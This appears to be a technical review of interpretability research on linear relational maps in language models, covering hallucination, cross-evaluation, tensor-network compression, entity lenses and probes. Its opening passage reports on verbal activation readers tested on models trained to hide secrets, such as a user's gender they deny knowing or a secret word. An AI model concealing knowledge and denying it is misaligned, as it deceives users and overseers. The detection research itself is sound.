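In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested readers on information absent from the text. They trained the readers on about a million varied examples and applied them to models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models had learned to answer as if the user belonged to a particular gender while denying any knowledge of it. The reader received hidden states from prompts that didn't reveal the user's gender and had to name it. On this task and two others, it outperformed all the earlier methods that use a model's internals.

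On a task where the model hides a secret word, the reader was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of this kind. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. These results answer the objection about text better than the six factual relations could. But methods that use only the model's text were also competitive, and the best of them beat the reader on one of the three tasks.

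*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current verbal readers hallucinate, give vague answers and are hard to evaluate because they may be reconstructing the text. Improved training made the readers more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev in which a reader's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes classified the same states more accurately. A linear method is still a strong choice for a single attribute with known labels, such as gender, while verbal readers are more attractive when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

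### Linear relations and hallucination

If one linear map captures a relation for all subjects, it should also return an output for a subject unfamiliar to the model. Lu, Liu and colleagues propose in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that this makes models hallucinate, meaning they give a specific answer when they don't know the correct one. Without such a map, the model may refuse more readily.

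To test this, they chose 15 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and invented 200 subjects for each. They asked four models questions such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. Any specific answer, such as "United States", counted as a hallucination. Separately, they measured how linear each relation is for real subjects. They fitted W and b by regression on three quarters of the subject-object pairs and calculated, on the rest,

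linearity = mean of [cos(W s + b, o) − cos(s, o)],

where cos is cosine similarity. A high value means that the map brings the subject's state much closer to the direction of the answer's state.

| Model | Mean hallucination rate | Correlation with linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 0.60 |

All four models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, and the correlation remained positive whichever relation the researchers left out. It was also positive (0.58) in a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters, so it isn't confined to small models. When a model gave a wrong answer about a real subject, the answer was more often of the right type if the relation was more linear. For example, the model might name a real company as the maker of a product.

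This is still not evidence that linearity causes hallucination. Each correlation is based on 15 relations, which differ in ways other than linearity. For example, a relation with few common answers is easier to fit with a linear map and easier to guess. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of answers, which gives less weight to rare ones, the effect of linearity remained positive but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088). It stayed significant under their five other controls for the distribution of answers. How often a relation occurs in the training text could also affect both linearity and the tendency to answer, but they could not measure that frequency.

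The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In the main experiment, the models were told to answer with a single short phrase, which discourages refusal. Without this instruction, Llama hallucinated on only 0.1 percent of questions and its correlation disappeared, though the correlation persisted in the other three models. When the models were told to answer only if they knew the answer, the hallucination rate was zero or close to it in three models and 4 percent in Mistral, so a linear relation doesn't force a model to invent an answer.

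Lu and colleagues did not check whether the models use the maps when they invent an answer. They fitted the maps to real subjects and never applied them to the models' states for invented subjects. A causal test would require changing the relevant part of the state for an invented subject and checking whether the model then refuses or gives a different answer that the map predicts.

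## The view that the maps extract properties, not relations

Christ and colleagues argue that a map extracts a coarse property of the subject, such as its associated country, whether the subject is a landmark, a food or a city. They dispute that each map belongs to one particular relation, although reading a university from a hidden state, or changing "trumpet" to "guitar", seems to require such a map. If they are right, the maps for "landmark in country" and "food from country" are two estimates of the same thing.

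### Cross-evaluation

To test this, they apply each map to the subjects of every other relation, a procedure they call cross-evaluation. For relations 1 to k with maps f₁ to fₖ, they fill a grid in which

F(j, l) = share of the subjects of relation l for which map fⱼ gives the right answer.

The diagonal of the grid shows each map's score on its own relation. If every map were specific to its relation, only the scores on the diagonal would be high. If the food map and the landmark map extract the same property, each should also score well on the other's subjects. Christ and colleagues call these scores faithfulness, but they compare the map's output with the dataset's answer instead of the model's own answer.

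They began with GPT-J and the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues had collected, which mostly have little in common. Most maps did best on their own relation, but in several cases a map scored above 0.7 on a different one. Some of these overlaps have nothing to do with meaning. The map for the first letter of a word also works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

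Christ and colleagues then built an extended dataset of 79 relations, many of which they expected to fall into groups that share a property. If they were right, each group should form a block of high scores in the grid.

| Expected property | Relations | Example | What the grid showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 8 | Ethnic group and country | One block |
| Antonym | 5 | Preposition and its opposite | One block |
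| Year | 8 | War and the year it started | One block |
| Identity | 5 | Chip and its manufacturer | One block |
| Gender | 8 | Occupation and gender | Two blocks |
| Age | 6 | Animal and its young | No block |

Scores between blocks were zero where the relations shared no property. The block structure found in GPT-J also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

The identity and age groups show that a shared property is hard to define. In the identity group, a map only has to copy something already in the subject's name, as when a chip is named after its maker. Chips and mathematical theorems have no relevant property in common, yet the map for each works on the other's subjects. A high off-diagonal score can therefore mean that both maps copy from the subject's name.

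The maps extract something narrower than a topic, since no map for one age relation worked for another. One of these relations pairs "sheep" with "lamb" and another pairs "interns" with "young", so a map for one is unlikely to give the right answers for the other.

### The gender block and its missing baseline

The maps for occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were interchangeable, each scoring around 0.65 on its own relation and on the other two. The occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristics map did. The maps for named individuals, such as actors and athletes, formed the second block. The extended dataset leaves out the relation between first names and gender.

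A score of 0.65 is hard to interpret when there are only two possible answers. The usual comparison is the majority baseline, the score from always giving the relation's most common answer. Christ and colleagues mark these baselines in their plots but don't state the values for the gender relations. With two answers, the baseline is at least 0.5 and may be much higher. If the dataset lists 20 of its 30 characteristics under the same gender, always giving that answer scores 0.67.

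Even with a 50 percent baseline, any one cell would provide only weak evidence. Coin tosses would get 20 or more of the 30 characteristics right about 5 percent of the time, and 12 or more of the 19 occupations right about 18 percent of the time.

Maps that always give the same answer would also be interchangeable. If all three returned "man" for every subject, they would score identically on a given relation, and the block would look much as it does now. This is plausible because Valer and colleagues found outputs strongly biased towards particular tokens in two of their tests of Jacobian maps.

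The occupation map's advantage on characteristics is some evidence against the possibility that the maps always output "man", because two maps that did so would score the same. The split between the two gender blocks is weaker evidence against it. A map that always outputs "man" would get every male actor right, so it should do fairly well in both blocks. But the split could still arise if "man" were the more common label in one block and "woman" in the other, and the maps leaned accordingly. Reporting accuracy separately for subjects labelled "woman" and subjects labelled "man" would show whether the maps give a constant answer, because a constant answer scores 100 percent on one group and zero on the other.

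Scoring these relations against the listed answers also marks a map wrong when it correctly reproduces a GPT-J answer that differs from the listed stereotype. The 0.65 therefore can't be compared with the 98 percent that Hernandez and colleagues measured for occupations against the model's own answers.

Christ and colleagues also don't specify which kind of map they cross-evaluated in the grid. They write that they train their maps on correct answers instead of taking them from the Jacobian, but they also compute Jacobian maps as baselines. A freely trained map with more than 16 million entries could fit 30 characteristics perfectly, yet the characteristics map got only about 65 percent on its own relation. So the maps were probably Jacobian maps, or else the scores come from subjects left out of training. The kind of map matters because a trained map, like a probe, may rely on information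 that the model doesn't use.

### The blocks with many answers

The argument does not depend on the gender block, because the scores within the country and antonym blocks, which Christ and colleagues describe as high, are much harder to explain by constant answers. The 100 adjectives in the dataset have 95 different antonyms, so no antonym can occur more than six times, and giving the same answer every time would score at most 6 percent.

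Antonyms also rule out the alternative explanation that maps transfer whenever their relations have the same set of answers. Shared answers could explain part of the country block, since an offset that favours country names would help with both landmarks and foods. But the opposites of prepositions are mostly prepositions, and the opposites of adjectives are adjectives, so a map that works for both must do more than favour a fixed list of words.

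The country block best supports the view that the maps extract properties. Its subjects include foods, landmarks, languages, ethnic groups and the heads of electoral commissions, and a map fitted on one kind of subject works on others. The simplest explanation is that GPT-J represents the associated country similarly for all of them.

The word "property" fits antonyms less well, because "cold" isn't a property of "hot" in the way that France is a property of the Eiffel Tower. The maps for adjectives and nouns seem to compute the same relation for two classes of words. One could also describe the country block as a single relation, "is associated with the country", that the dataset divides by type of subject. Both blocks show that a map can be independent of the type of subject, but they don't yet show that it is independent of the relation.

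### Compressing the maps

Christ and colleagues began by observing that a small shared model can replace a whole collection of maps. One matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them have about 788 million. The replacement is a tensor network, a set of small arrays that multiply together to produce a larger one. It takes a vector representing a relation and returns that relation's matrix.

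In the simpler of their two designs, this works in three steps. The network first compresses the subject's state from 4,096 numbers to, say, 100. It then multiplies the result by a small matrix that depends on the relation, and finally expands it to 4,096 numbers again:

W = P (r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + … + r₈C₈) Q.

Q compresses the state and P expands it. All relations share P, Q and eight 100 × 100 matrices, C₁ to C₈. Only the weights r₁ to r₈ differ between relations, and the network computes them from the relation's vector. P, Q and the array that produces the weights together have 851,968 entries, and the eight small matrices have 80,000, for a total of about 932,000.

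They trained such networks to give the correct answers while leaving GPT-J unchanged. Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored well above the separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41 with about 788 million parameters.

Most of the 788 million entries were never needed, so the reduction is less dramatic than it looks. A rank-2 matrix is the product of two thin matrices with 8,192 entries each, so 47 separate ones need only about 770,000 parameters. Christ and colleagues trained low-rank maps of this kind for each relation, and the tensor networks clearly outperformed them too. This comparison is more informative because it indicates that sharing parts between relations helps beyond making each map smaller.

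The benefit of sharing is still weak evidence for the property view, because Christ and colleagues got the compression result on the original 47 relations, whose maps mostly don't work for the other relations. They conclude that the networks exploit regularities across relations besides the overlaps in meaning. Many maps may use the same few dimensions of the subject's state, even if they extract different things from it.

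Training scores are also a poor guide to how the networks perform on subjects outside the training set. When Christ and colleagues held out a quarter of the subject-object pairs in the extended dataset, the networks got 42 percent of them right on average, compared with 30 percent for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. They beat the baseline on 49 of the 79 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on 22. So a shared network does learn something that carries over to new subjects, but its average advantage over the baseline is only 12 percentage points.

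### New relations and arithmetic

A tensor network can also produce a map for a relation outside its training data, given a vector for that relation. If the maps vary smoothly with the relation's meaning, these new maps should work. Christ and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the extended dataset's relations and tested it on the other 20. It beat the majority baseline on 15 of them and the Jacobian map on 12.

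They nevertheless regard this as limited generalization. The network succeeded only where the training set contained a relation so close in meaning to the new one that their maps were practically interchangeable. It could identify a new relation as being about countries and return a country map, but it couldn't construct a map for a property absent from the training set. Adding a nonlinear network to process the relation's vector did not substantially improve the results.

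The same method worked almost perfectly in arithmetic. The test used 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", each with 101 to 201 pairs, and again left out a quarter of the relations. The network's maps for the missing relations gave the right number 96 percent of the time, averaged over three runs.

This is an important exception to the property view. Adding 6 to 13 gives 19 and adding 7 gives 20, so a map that works for one relation gives the wrong answer for every subject of the other. No coarse property of 13 could supply both answers. Linear maps can therefore distinguish closely related relations, and a network can learn how the maps change from one relation to the next. Christ and colleagues suggest that extending this to general knowledge would require a much denser sample of relations and a similarly regular arrangement of their maps.

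They also replaced the relation vectors in the arithmetic experiment with random ones. The network could still memorize its training examples perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out pairs fell drastically. When they randomized the vectors for the numbers instead, small networks couldn't learn even the training examples. So the compression depends on meaningful representations of subjects and objects, and a perfect training score doesn't show that the network has learned how relations are connected.

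### Two relations with the same subjects

Testing whether a map is specific to its relation requires two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer but different correct answers. The extended dataset contains such a pair, the colour of a fruit's inside and the colour of its outside. Each map did about as well on the other's relation as on its own, which supports the view that the maps extract properties. But the test is weak, because both maps scored only around 0.3 and many fruits have a similar colour inside and out.

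Rohweder and colleagues ran a better experiment in OLMo-3-7B. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model knew both cities. They combined the offset b from one relation with the subject part, βW s, from the other, rather than swapping whole maps. They did the same for 24 athletes, with sport and playing position as the two relations.

| Relation that supplies the offset | Subjects | Right answers with its own subject part | With the other relation's subject part | With the offset alone |
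|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The map named 12 capitals when it combined the offset for capitals with the matrix for largest cities. That matrix therefore contains the information needed to find a country's capital, and the offset determines which kind of city the map names. Presumably the matrix raises the scores of several cities in the country, while the offset raises the scores of capitals everywhere. For athletes, the offset alone gets some answers right because there are fewer possible positions and sports, but the subject parts are again nearly interchangeable.

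The numbers are small, and the unaltered maps get only 12 of the 22 countries right. However, Rohweder and colleagues repeated the swap with 500 different sets of examples for the offset, and on average the maps with the borrowed subject part scored within one or two subjects of the original. Their result supports a narrower version of the property view, in which the matrix extracts information that several relations can use, as Christ and colleagues propose, but the whole map, including its offset, can be specific to one relation.

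## The view that the subject's representation decides what is linear

If one relation's matrix can be used for another, the matrix may mostly bring out what the subject's hidden state already contains. Rohweder and colleagues argue that the success of a linear map depends largely on the subject's state and much less on the relation. A linear map can easily produce "Paris" from the state for "France" if "Paris" is already prominent there, but it cannot produce the name of Apple's CEO if the state for "Apple" contains hardly any trace of it. It should then be possible to predict how faithful a map will be without prompting the model about the relation.

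### How an attribute enters the subject's state and leaves it

The view builds on Geva and colleagues' three-step account of factual recall. In the early layers, the model adds many attributes to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last position of the prompt. In later layers, attention at that position extracts the requested attribute.

To test the first step, they set parts of GPT-2 to zero at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time, and measured the change in the share of top-scoring tokens that were related to the subject. Zeroing the early feed-forward networks lowered this share by about 88 percent on average, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30 percent.

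To study the other two steps, they stopped the last position from attending to particular words over several layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the last position before the attribute does. For 68.2 percent of prompts, the update that attention added to the last position had the model's answer as its top token in at least one layer. Extraction became up to 50 percent less frequent when the researchers gave these attention layers early states of the subject that had not yet been enriched.

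Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens were ranked using the subject's state. An answer can therefore be available in the state without ranking near the top.

This account may explain why linear maps work. An attention head multiplies its input state by fixed matrices, so if it attends equally strongly to every subject, its output is a linear function of the subject's state, apart from normalization. A relation's linear map might then approximate what a few heads do, though Geva and colleagues did not test this. They also found that in 30 percent of extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J, some head's weights alone linked the subject to the answer. Part of the fact may therefore be stored in the head rather than in the subject's state.

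The first step also works differently in some models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Early feed-forward networks contributed most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention contributed more in the Qwen-based ones. One way of disabling attention in the Qwen-based models had little effect, though, and only a more drastic one confirmed its importance. The view about linearity requires the attributes to reach the subject's state, but it doesn't matter which component puts them there.

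### Facts that often appear in the training text

A model has more chances to learn that "France" goes with "Paris" if its training text often mentions them together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested whether the frequency of such pairings predicts linearity. They used OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, and searched about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 subjects and objects from 25 factual relations. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they used counts from whole documents.

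They preferred the causality score to faithfulness, because a model early in training often gives the same token for every subject, which makes faithfulness misleadingly high. The causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object co-occurred. The correlation was only 0.66 with the frequency of the subject and 0.59 with that of the object. Average causality exceeded 90 percent once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred often enough:

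| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

The researchers also tested the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that passed the threshold early also had high scores early. This makes it less likely that linearity simply comes with longer training.

OLMo-7B can also state facts correctly when no good linear map captures the relation. It named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but the linear map's causality score was 44 percent. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Low co-occurrence could also explain the result for CEOs, where GPT-J gives the correct answers and Hernandez and colleagues suspected a nonlinear procedure.

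The link is weaker elsewhere. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation was 0.42. When Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness as the score in the newer OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation with co-occurrence was 0.46, lower than the 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. They also counted differently, by whole documents, so the change of score may not be the only reason for the lower correlation.

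None of these correlations shows that frequency causes linearity, and Merullo and colleagues say that training new models to test this would have cost too much. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. In the simplest version, every person had one biography, and the attributes always came in the same order.

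The model was trained on each biography hundreds of times and learned to recite it. But a nearly linear probe could not predict a person's employer until just before the employer's name appeared in the text. Earlier in the text, its accuracy was about 2 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for always guessing the most common employer. Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order. With this training data, the probe recovered all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text. After further training on questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 96.6 percent of questions about the other half, compared with 9.7 percent when each person had only one biography.

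This is causal evidence that the training text determines whether an attribute becomes readable at a person's name. It also suggests that the number of repetitions matters less than their variety. If a person's biography is always worded the same way, the model can predict the employer from the preceding sentences, so it doesn't have to connect the employer with the name. These results cast doubt on Merullo and colleagues' speculation that the way a text presents a fact has minimal impact. In ordinary text, a pair that occurs 1,000 times probably occurs in many different sentences, so the counts Merullo and colleagues used can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of variety.

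### A theory in which every relation is linear

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues give a mathematical version of the view in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In their construction, a subject's vector is a sum of its attributes, each in its own block of numbers. A small network then lets through only the block for the relation in the prompt.

Suppose the code for "trumpet" is (1, 0) in the block for instruments and the code for "America" is (0, 1) in the block for countries. Miles Davis then has the vector (1, 0, 0, 1). If the prompt is about his instrument, the network can subtract 5 from the last two numbers and replace every negative number with zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0, 0). If the prompt is about his country, the network does the same to the first two numbers and gets (0, 0, 0, 1). It can do this without any other information about Miles Davis.

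They prove that for N subjects and R relations, a transformer with one layer can answer every question correctly if its vectors have

6 R log N + 1

numbers. Doubling the number of subjects therefore makes each vector longer by a fixed amount. Earlier theories assumed random vectors for the subjects and needed a network that grew in proportion to the number of facts. The saving is in the network only, since every subject still needs a vector of its own and the total number of parameters is similar.

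Each relation in this construction has an exact linear map, which picks out one block, even though the theorem assumes that no two subjects share an answer in any relation. That assumption is nearly true of people and their fathers. A large answer space therefore doesn't prevent linearity in principle, and the theory alone can't explain why the map for fathers fails in GPT-J. One possibility is that GPT-J's vectors are too short to hold a separate block for every relation. When the researchers trained models with vectors that were too short for their facts, about 80 percent of the errors were answers about the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if the blocks had overlapped.

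Training can find such a solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. When the vectors were long enough, a linear map for each relation recovered the attributes of held-out subjects almost perfectly. In another test, they froze the trained network, made up a new set of facts and computed subject vectors to encode them. The network answered many of the new questions without further training, so it had learned to select attributes rather than just memorize the original facts.

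They then looked for linearly encoded attributes in five real models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the state at the subject's last token to the output layer's vector for the answer's first token. They scored each map on held-out subjects by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films.

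For people, the initial token vectors alone gave 0.44, which is not surprising because the last part of a surname often hints at someone's native language or birthplace. The increase from 0.44 to 0.69 is better evidence that the layers add attributes, as Geva and colleagues proposed. The researchers had compiled these facts with a language model's help, so they repeated the test on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models got right. The maps ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common answer.

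Because these maps are trained, they show that the state contains the information, not that the model uses it. In the Wikidata test, they worked best about three quarters of the way through the model, while the maps of Hernandez and colleagues worked best in early layers and often failed in late ones. An attribute can stay readable in the subject's state after later layers have stopped reading it from there. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they have causal evidence only for their small artificial models.

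### A lens that knows nothing about the relation

To predict faithfulness, Rohweder and colleagues needed a way to measure how prominent an answer is in the subject's state. They adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This lens uses derivatives to estimate which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. For each layer, it has one matrix:

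J = mean of (derivative of the final state at position t′ with respect to the state at position t)

The mean is taken over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Passing J h through the output layer gives a ranked list of tokens for a state h. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The linear map of Hernandez and colleagues uses the same kind of derivative, but for a single relation and with an offset.

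In one test, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the lens's directions for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The lens is much less useful in roughly the first third of the layers, where its lists are mostly uninterpretable.

Rohweder and colleagues replaced the 1,000 general prompts with a few subjects of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "[subject] is known for". They call the result an entity lens, and it has two versions. For a subject with state s and reference subjects with states sᵢ and Jacobians Jᵢ,

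noncontrastive lens = mean of Jᵢ s

contrastive lens = mean of Jᵢ (s − sᵢ).

The contrastive version removes what the subject has in common with the references. For Russia, this should favour "Kremlin" over "Europe" if the references are other European countries. It can also remove the answer if the references share it. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the eight reference people spoke other languages and 665 when they all spoke French. The noncontrastive version gave median ranks of 64 and 55 in the same two cases.

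Neither version uses a template or any answers from the relation under test. Rohweder and colleagues applied the lens at layer 17 of OLMo-3-7B and recorded how highly it ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. The table shows some of their scores, converted from a logarithmic scale to approximate ranks.

| Relation | Median rank of the answer in the lens | Faithfulness of the linear map |
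|---|---|---|
| City and country | 3 | 89% |
| Country and capital | 7 | 88% |
| Athlete and sport | 17 | 95% |
| Person and occupation | 550 | 71% |
| Person and father | 5,100 | 7% |
| Company and headquarters | 17,000 | 54% |
| US president and birth year | 28,000 | 74% |
| Company and CEO | 32,000 | 5% |

Across all 28 relations, the rank correlation between the contrastive lens's score and faithfulness was 0.74. It was 0.78 after controlling for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer tokens are. Leaving out all relations about any one type of subject, such as people, gave values between 0.70 and 0.80, so no single type produces the result.

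Some of this agreement might come from the shared method, since the lens and the linear maps both average derivatives over a few similar subjects. Rohweder and colleagues avoid this problem with a second measure, in which they let the model write freely about each subject and checked whether the right answer came up. Across 14 relations, this predicted how often the lens had the answer in its top five, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The same figures give a rank correlation of about 0.7 between the free-writing measure and the faithfulness of the linear maps. This is good support for the view, because free writing involves no linear approximation.

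The table also contains clear exceptions. Fathers rank higher in the lens than company headquarters, but the map for headquarters is far more faithful. Rohweder and colleagues found that relations with few subjects per answer tend to score below the lens's prediction and relations with many subjects per answer above it, so prominence and the size of the answer space both matter. Birth years score high on faithfulness partly because OLMo-3-7B splits a year such as 1743 into "174" and "3", and only the first token counts.

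### Using the lens in place of the subject part

Rohweder and colleagues also tried the noncontrastive lens in the experiment that exchanged parts of the maps for capitals and largest cities. They kept the relation's offset but replaced the subject part, βW s, with β times the lens's output for the same subject. If the map requires only what the subject's state makes available, the replacement should work about as well.

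| Relation | Subjects | Right answers with the original map | With the lens for the same subject | With the lens for a different type of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 3 |

For athletes, the lens was nearly as good as the original subject part, even though its prompt mentions neither sport nor position. For cities, it recovered only about half of the answers. The result for positions also varied widely with the examples used for the offset. Across 500 other sets of examples, the number of right answers ranged from 7 to 20 out of 24, and the offset alone gets 7. The subject's state evidently supplies much of what these maps need, but for cities the matrix still depends partly on the prompt about the relation.

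The father and mother relations would have made a stronger test. They share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer, so an offset could not separate them by favouring cities or sports. But both maps are only 7 percent faithful, which is too inaccurate for recombining them to be useful.

### How well the prediction holds in other models

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison in six other models. Their comparison included the logit lens and Geva and colleagues' measure of enrichment, the share of top tokens related to the subject. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with faithfulness.

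| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Logit lens | Share of related tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 | −0.10 |

The entity lens has a positive correlation in every model, but the correlation is weakest in GPT-J, the source of most of the evidence about linear relations. In Qwen3 8B, the logit lens does better. This counts against the entity lens as a tool more than against the view, because the logit lens also measures how prominent an answer is in the subject's state.

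More surprisingly, the last column shows that relations whose subjects have states full of related words are no more linear than others, and in OLMo and Gemma they are less linear. A state full of related words is therefore not enough to make a relation linear. If the view is right, the particular answer has to be prominent in the state.

The entity lens is also sensitive to its prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the original wording gave a correlation of only 0.34. The researchers then noticed unusually large hidden states at the start of the text and put a line break before the subject, which raised the correlation to 0.66. Other wordings gave values from 0.24 to 0.73. Since they made this change after seeing the low result, the Qwen3 8B result is weaker confirmation than the OLMo result.

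Rohweder and colleagues say that their main result is a correlation, and that the maps need not use the same part of the state as the lens. The view also does not easily explain the link between linearity and invented answers in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, because no country should be prominent in the state for a made-up subject such as "Tedoso Hall". Perhaps the words in the name suggest a country, or the model defaults to a typical answer of the right kind. In either case, a relation's linearity would reflect more than the facts a model has stored about the relation's subjects.

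### The gender of first names

The gender of first names exceeds the lens's prediction by 29 percentage points, the most of any relation in OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues explain that no name is mainly known for its gender, but that the map only has to choose between two answers. If so, a linear map can reproduce gender even though it isn't a prominent attribute.

The evidence for this exception is weak. Faithfulness was 53 percent, which is high compared with the lens's prediction, but a map that always gives the same answer could score about the same. The map may therefore not distinguish the names at all.

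The lens's prediction also depends on which tokens count as an answer. The 29-point gap comes from counting only the exact token the model gives. Elsewhere, Rohweder and colleagues list a score for the same relation that corresponds to a median rank of about 11, apparently because it counts any word of the matching gender. By that measure, gender is among the most prominent attributes in the study, and the linear map does worse than the lens predicts.

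The phrase "is known for" is a poor way to look for gender because it elicits what is notable about a subject. Rohweder and colleagues note that a state may encode gender well even if the model does not treat it as notable.

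## Does the result depend on the wording of the prompt or the fitting method?

The linear map for the gender of first names was 80 percent faithful in GPT-J and 53 percent in OLMo-3-7B. The two models may represent gender differently, but the gap could also come from the measurement, because faithfulness depends on the wording of the prompt, the method of fitting the map, the scaling factor β and the layer. If these choices change the score a lot, whether a representation counts as "linear" depends on the test as much as on the model.

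### Several templates for one relation

Hernandez and colleagues fitted maps for four relations, using two to four prompt templates for each. For athletes, the templates were "[subject] plays the sport of", a version with "plays professionally in", and a question.

| Relation | Templates | Faithfulness | Causality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 4 | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete and sport | 3 | 78–81% | 90% |
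| Person and occupation | 3 | 41–46% | 55–58% |
| Adjective and superlative | 2 | 92–93% | 96–97% |

No score changed by more than 5 points. For the first three relations, the choice of the eight examples affected faithfulness more than the template did, with standard deviations of 6 to 14 points across draws. Occupations also scored far below capitals under every wording.

Their results for prompts with only the subject, and for prompts without the words "plays the sport of", also suggest that wording has little effect on how linear a relation is. But removing those words changed the layers at which the sport relation looked linear.

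The check is weaker than it looks from the table, because every prompt also contained completed examples of the relation. The examples may be enough to show what kind of answer should follow, so changing the wording may have little effect. The researchers also tested only subjects for which GPT-J gave the listed answer, so if a new template changed GPT-J's answer for a subject, they excluded that subject and the score didn't fall.

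None of the four relations was about gender, where wording could matter more. A country's capital is the same however the question is worded, but no fact determines the gender that goes with "nurse", so a model might answer differently for a "typical" nurse and for "the nurse". How often GPT-J gave the listed gender for an occupation varied with the setup, from never in one version of the paper's appendix to most of the time in another.

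### A probe trained on the model's probabilities

Valer and colleagues changed the fitting method. They train a linear probe to reproduce the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of answers. The input h is the hidden state for a sentence on its own, and the target is the model's answer when a prompt asks a question about that sentence. The probe has a list of weights w and a constant b for each allowed answer:

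q(answer) = exp(w · h + b) / (sum of the same expression over all allowed answers).

If p is the model's probability for an answer, rescaled so that the allowed answers add up to 1, training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = sum over answers of p log(p / q).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives "woman" 95 percent and "man" 5 percent, a probe that gives "woman" 90 percent has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that gives it 60 percent has a divergence of about 0.33.

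With only two answers, the formula implies that log [q(woman) / q(man)] is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. So for gender, this method would be an ordinary logistic regression fitted to the model's own probabilities instead of a researcher's labels. Researchers would not need to list which occupations are stereotypically male.

Valer and colleagues tested four attributes other than gender: which of 20 languages a sentence is in, whether its main verb is in the past, present or future, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They used four datasets of 8,090 to 10,000 sentences and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both in versions trained to follow instructions. They trained the probe on 80 percent of the sentences and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same probe after shuffling the hidden states among the sentences.

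The table gives the F1 score for agreement with the model's top answer at a middle layer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed answers and false alarms.

| Attribute | Llama, LRE | Llama, probe | Llama, shuffled | Gemma, LRE | Gemma, probe | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
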